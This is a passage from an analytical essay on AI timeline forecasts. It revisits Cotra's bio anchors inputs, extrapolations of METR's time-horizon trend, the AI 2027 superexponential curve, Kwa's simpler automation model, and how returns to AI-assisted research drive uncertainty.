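| GATE, 2025 | As Cotra, spread over a range of tasks | The same, plus investment | 2034 |
| AI Futures, December 2025 | Time-horizon trend | Software progress | 2032 |

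AI Futures Project gives all four dates, but they refer to different events. The last date is for a *superhuman coder*, which is a stronger version of the Automated Coder and would arrive before AI could do every cognitive job.

### What went wrong with Cotra's inputs

Five years of data now exist to check Cotra's inputs, though her date can't be compared with an outcome because transformative AI has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks the inputs using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 for a report card on Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x.

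Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 1.3x a year and Crox at 3x. This difference accounts for roughly 77 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale, though the 3x is itself uncertain. Cotra's main evidence was a study in which the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year. She then lowered the figure because she reasoned that a narrow, well-defined test would be easier to optimise than transformative AI. That adjustment explains about 30 per cent of the error in algorithmic progress, and the rest came from the image data. Cotra wrote then that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

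Astral Codex Ten finds less fault with the threshold. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. The distance to the threshold was about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 21.6 years to cover at 3.6x a year and 11.7 years at 10.7x. To bring the date forward by the same ten years or so by changing the threshold alone, Cotra would have had to lower it by a factor of about 300,000.

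The same post says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has the right growth figures. Crox in fact changed two things. He also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He reported enough results to fill in the four-run comparison used earlier for two forecasters:

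| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Updated growth | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years and the lower threshold alone by eight. Together they save eleven, because a shorter distance leaves less time for faster growth to save. Averaging the two orders gives about four years to growth and seven to the threshold. (His headline date of 2030 also allows for a slowdown in spending.)

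In Davidson's model the threshold mattered more than growth, the opposite of the conclusion about Cotra's model. The evidence for the change in growth is also better. Growth in compute is measured, whereas Crox concedes that the 2.5 per cent is hard to ground in data and thinks anything from 1 to 10 per cent is possible.

Cotra let readers vary her inputs, but in her own range she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the report two years later, thought it was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of compute prices. The published range therefore left out most of the uncertainty in the growth rate.

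### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest timeline model extends METR's time-horizon trend at a constant rate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours. If automating AI research takes a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon would have to double 7.4 times (log₂(2,000/12)).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times of 89 days for the period since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The table shows the wait in years.

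| Required horizon | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 hours | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

A tenfold higher target always adds 3.3 doublings, which take 0.8 years at the fastest rate, 1.2 at the middle rate and 1.8 at the slowest. The target's effect depends on the rate, so a claim that a higher target adds about a year holds at only one rate. This interaction disappears when the wait is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the target could be anywhere from 200 to 20,000 hours and the doubling time from 89 to 196 days, and both ranges cover the same probability, the target accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the wait and the doubling time for about 40 per cent.

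The target could be more uncertain than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asks whether a horizon of one month at 80 per cent success would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. These horizons are 10 doublings apart, which would take 2.5 years at the fastest rate and 5.5 years at the slowest.

The estimated doubling time depends on how much of the record is used, because the growth rate may have changed over time. Kokotajlo suspects that growth has been fast since 2024 because developers greatly expanded *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from trial and reward. They cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute. If he is right, the 89-day doubling time reflects a temporary burst, and the longer record is a better guide to the next five years.

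The measurements are uncertain too. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and published a study, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Starting from a horizon 20 per cent lower adds a third of a doubling, or one to two months. Lowering only the latest points also flattens the trend. Over two years of growth at 89 days per doubling, a 20 per cent cut at the end raises the doubling time to about 93 days, which delays the 2,000-hour date by almost another month. Because of how METR fits a curve to the results, a model that improves on some tasks can also get a shorter measured horizon.

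The limited range of reliable measurements matters much more than these corrections. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and about seven of the 7.4 doublings between 12 and 2,000 hours lie beyond that limit. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time with human experts, and Kokotajlo worries that METR will have to stop before anyone can tell whether the trend is bending.

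### The shape of the curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. One of its two timeline models extrapolated METR's horizons and gave substantial weight to a *superexponential* curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected that this assumption outweighed the data. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

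d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, the total time for n doublings approaches 10d, where d is the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the target or the starting horizon. If the target is 13 doublings away and today's horizon turns out to be a thousand times shorter than estimated, reaching the target takes about ten more doublings.

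| | 13 doublings | 23 doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 58 months | 104 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling 10 per cent shorter | 34 months | 41 months | 7 months |

A thousandfold error in the measured input shifts the superexponential forecast by seven months. The forecast is insensitive to the evidence because the assumed curve largely determines the date. titotal also pointed out that several quite different curves fit the same few years of data. In the second model, titotal criticised the forecasters for using judgement to set the date when AI would master one set of research tasks, even though they had already fitted a curve to the scores.

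The forecasters replied that judgement is a legitimate way to adjust a fitted curve, and that theirs was still the "least bad" timeline model available. They also agreed to make several changes. Their case for the superexponential curve is theoretical. If an AI will eventually beat humans at coding tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which an exponential curve never does.

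That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend comes. A horizon could double steadily until 2035 and then rise sharply, and if a horizon of a few months is enough to automate coding, the bend might come too late to matter. Kokotajlo himself doubts that the recent acceleration is the start of the bend, because progress sped up at the same time on other benchmarks, which nobody expects to follow such a curve.

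With median inputs, the AI 2027 horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential curve. The newer AI Futures Model is more sensitive to the choice of curve. Under Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an exponential curve delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months brings the date back to 2030. Thomas Kwa of METR found that the parameter controlling the curve's bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049, presumably with different values for the other inputs.

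### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to support so much of a forecast. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) he replaced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight, and horizons with f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The fraction follows an S-shaped curve:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = v × ln(effective compute) + constant

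Here v is the speed of automation. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough estimate needs no simulation. Kwa assumes that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. Going from the midpoint, 0.375, to 0.99 raises the left-hand side by 5.1. With 1/v at its midpoint of 2.85, the logarithm of effective compute must rise by 14.6, a factor of about two million. He assumes that algorithms improve 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year and its logarithm rises by 2.57. Dividing 14.6 by 2.57 gives 5.7 years, or late 2031, compared with the full model's median of 2032.

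| Input changed | Wait for 99 per cent automation (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 | 3.0 to 8.4 |
| Starting f from 0.5 to 0.25 | 5.1 to 6.3 |

The full sensitivity analysis in METR's note also shows that v matters a great deal. The other important parameter is β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, as in Whitfill's model. If β is 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves to 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute in research makes little difference, because both grow fast. Kwa reports that the median passes 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6; the rough calculation gives 2033 at that value. Much of that gap probably comes from his assumption that compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029, which delays late dates more than early ones.

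Dropping the time horizon removed the parameter that could move a date by 21 years, but it did not supply data on v, and Kwa describes his values as educated guesses. The model's range is narrower partly because it excludes the disputed superexponential curve by design. The model could be checked if companies measured how much AI speeds up their staff. If f was 0.2 at the start of 2025 and 0.375 a year later, the left-hand side rose by 0.88 in that year, and at that rate automation would reach 99 per cent 5.8 years later.

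### Two revisions to the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model put the superhuman coder five years later than the AI 2027 model had. AI Futures Project divides the delay as follows:

| Cause | Delay (years) |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before full automation of coding | 2 |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 |
| Experiment compute included as a limit on research | 1 |
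| New values for various parameters | 1 |

Only the second row is purely a change of inputs. The first and third rows, which account for three of the five years, are changes to the equations. The old model was built on the implicit assumption that software doesn't get harder to improve, and a bug in it exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. The last row mixes judgement with evidence, and 0.6 years of it come from horizons at 80 per cent success having grown more slowly than expected.

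Running the old model thousands of times with varied inputs would not have revealed those three years, because every run would have used the same faulty equations. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, now explicitly adjusts for such errors. The new model gives him a median of late 2030, which he moves to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and for data shortages that the model leaves out. He also moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are a judgement-based estimate of the model error δ in Kennedy and O'Hagan's scheme. He had also moved the old model's median from December 2028 to 2030, and he considers that adjustment vindicated.

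The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* of April 2026 changed both the doubling time, now 4 to 4.5 months, and the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. The straight-line formula shows roughly how such changes combine. If the target is ten doublings away and the old doubling time is 5.5 months, the wait is 55 months. Cutting the doubling time to 4.25 months saves 12.5 months. Cutting the required horizon to a quarter removes two doublings and saves 11 months. Making both changes saves 21 months, not 23.5, because the two removed doublings would have taken 4.25 months each instead of 5.5.

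In the full model, both changes lower the threshold. If horizons double faster for the same past growth in effective compute, each doubling takes less effective compute, and a lower requirement means fewer doublings. The model sets coding automation to 100 per cent at the threshold and fits the rest of the automation curve between there and today. Lowering the threshold therefore steepens the curve, so AI helps with research sooner and the date moves even earlier. The model also assumes a slowdown in compute and hiring in later years, and less of that slowdown happens before an earlier date. Both effects should make the full model respond more strongly than the straight line.

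### When AI speeds up AI research

Once AI does some of the research, algorithmic progress is partly an output. Let S be software efficiency and R the research effort going into it. In the AI Futures Model and in Kwa's, as in Whitfill's,

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

Now suppose that better software makes AI a better researcher, and that R rises in proportion to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β). The ratio

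r = m/β

is the *returns-to-research* parameter. If r is above 1, each improvement helps research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates with no extra chips or people. If r is below 1, progress slows unless something outside the loop keeps pushing. Each doubling of research effort takes b times as long as the last, where

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

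| r | b | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings | Years for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 164 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 | 46 | No limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 | 12 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Nothing jumps at r = 1 if the question is about the first few doublings. But moving r from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the time for ten doublings by about half and the time for 20 by about three quarters. The further ahead the outcome, the more the forecast depends on which side of 1 the parameter falls. (Real growth would stop somewhere, because software can't improve forever on a fixed set of chips.)

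The AI 2027 model used values of r of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, both well within the range where each doubling is faster than the last. In the new model's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so r is 0.79 and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. These figures cover only improvements in *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, after AI has taken over all the research. r is lower mostly because the new model uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, based on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range in other skills. The estimate is rough, and doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations.

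In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent, based mainly on how much more efficiently AI systems have come to achieve the same performance. Their simulations also use random values for the initial speed-up from full automation (2x to 32x) and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). The simulations give roughly a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress at recent rates fits into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that ten years does. Davidson and Houlden call part of this guesswork. The 38 and 60 per cent estimates use different definitions of progress, so they differ because of the model as well as its inputs.

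Today's loop is much weaker, if Kwa's assumptions are about right. His model has people doing the tasks that AI can't, so automating a fraction f multiplies their effort by 1/(1 − f). Half the tasks automated means a speed-up of 2x, and 99 per cent means 100x. Differentiating shows that a 1 per cent rise in effective compute raises this multiple by v × f per cent. If research responds to labour with an exponent α, then

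r = αvf/β

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges this is about 0.04, and with every parameter at its most favourable end it is 0.39. Even with f close to 1, the most favourable values give only 0.78, so his model never produces runaway growth by itself. Including research taste, as the AI Futures Model does, makes values above 1 possible.

### Restating the split in terms of outside causes

When a model has a feedback loop, dividing a forecast's uncertainty between "compute growth" and "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because compute growth and earlier algorithmic progress both cause some of the later algorithmic progress. The remedy is to divide the uncertainty among causes that the loop doesn't affect.

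Let c be the growth rate of compute and u the rate at which algorithms would improve in the long run if AI gave researchers no help, both in orders of magnitude a year. If r is constant and below 1, effective compute eventually grows at

e = (u + c)/(1 − r)

The table uses c = 0.7, which is 5x a year, and u = 0.4.

| r | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute growth | Loss if compute growth falls by 0.1 |
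|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 1.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 2.05 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 4.80 | 5.50 | 0.50 |

At today's apparent loop strength the correction is negligible. At 0.8, a fall in compute growth costs five times as much as it seems to. (If u also depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it costs more still.)

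Suppose r, c and u are independent, with standard deviations of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.15, and r is centred on 0.3. By the first-order rule, algorithmic progress then has a standard deviation of 0.40. A forecaster who treated it as a separate input would attribute 94 per cent of the variance to algorithms and 6 per cent to compute. Tracing the variance to outside causes instead attributes 63 per cent to the strength of the loop, 26 per cent to research without AI's help and 11 per cent to compute. Treating algorithmic progress as a separate input also understates the total variance by about 5 per cent, because it omits the covariance between compute and the progress that compute causes.

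The first version is a reason to collect more data on past algorithmic progress, which would narrow the uncertainty in u. The second is a reason to measure how much AI helps researchers and how quickly that help grows, since r accounts for the largest share of the variance. The slope of e with respect to r is (u + c)/(1 − r)², so r's share rises as the loop strengthens, and is 84 per cent when r is 0.6 and the uncertainties are the same. The first-order rule is already inaccurate at that value. Once r could plausibly exceed 1, there is no steady growth rate whose variance could be divided, so it is better to report the probability that r exceeds 1 and give separate forecasts for the two cases.

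For a large model, the analyst can separate the direct effect of each outside cause from the effect of feedback by running the model twice, once with AI's contribution to research frozen at today's level and once with it allowed to change. The difference between the two results is the effect of feedback. In GATE, the analyst also has to freeze investment in the first run, because higher output pays for more chips.

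Outside causes can still be linked. In the AI Futures Model, doublings shorten at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model in 17 per cent of all simulations, but in 35 per cent of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. The same parameters govern how much AI helps before and after that milestone, and the modellers also assumed that coding ability and research taste improve together. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is right, because if coding took longer to automate, far more compute would have accumulated by then and progress afterwards could be extremely fast.
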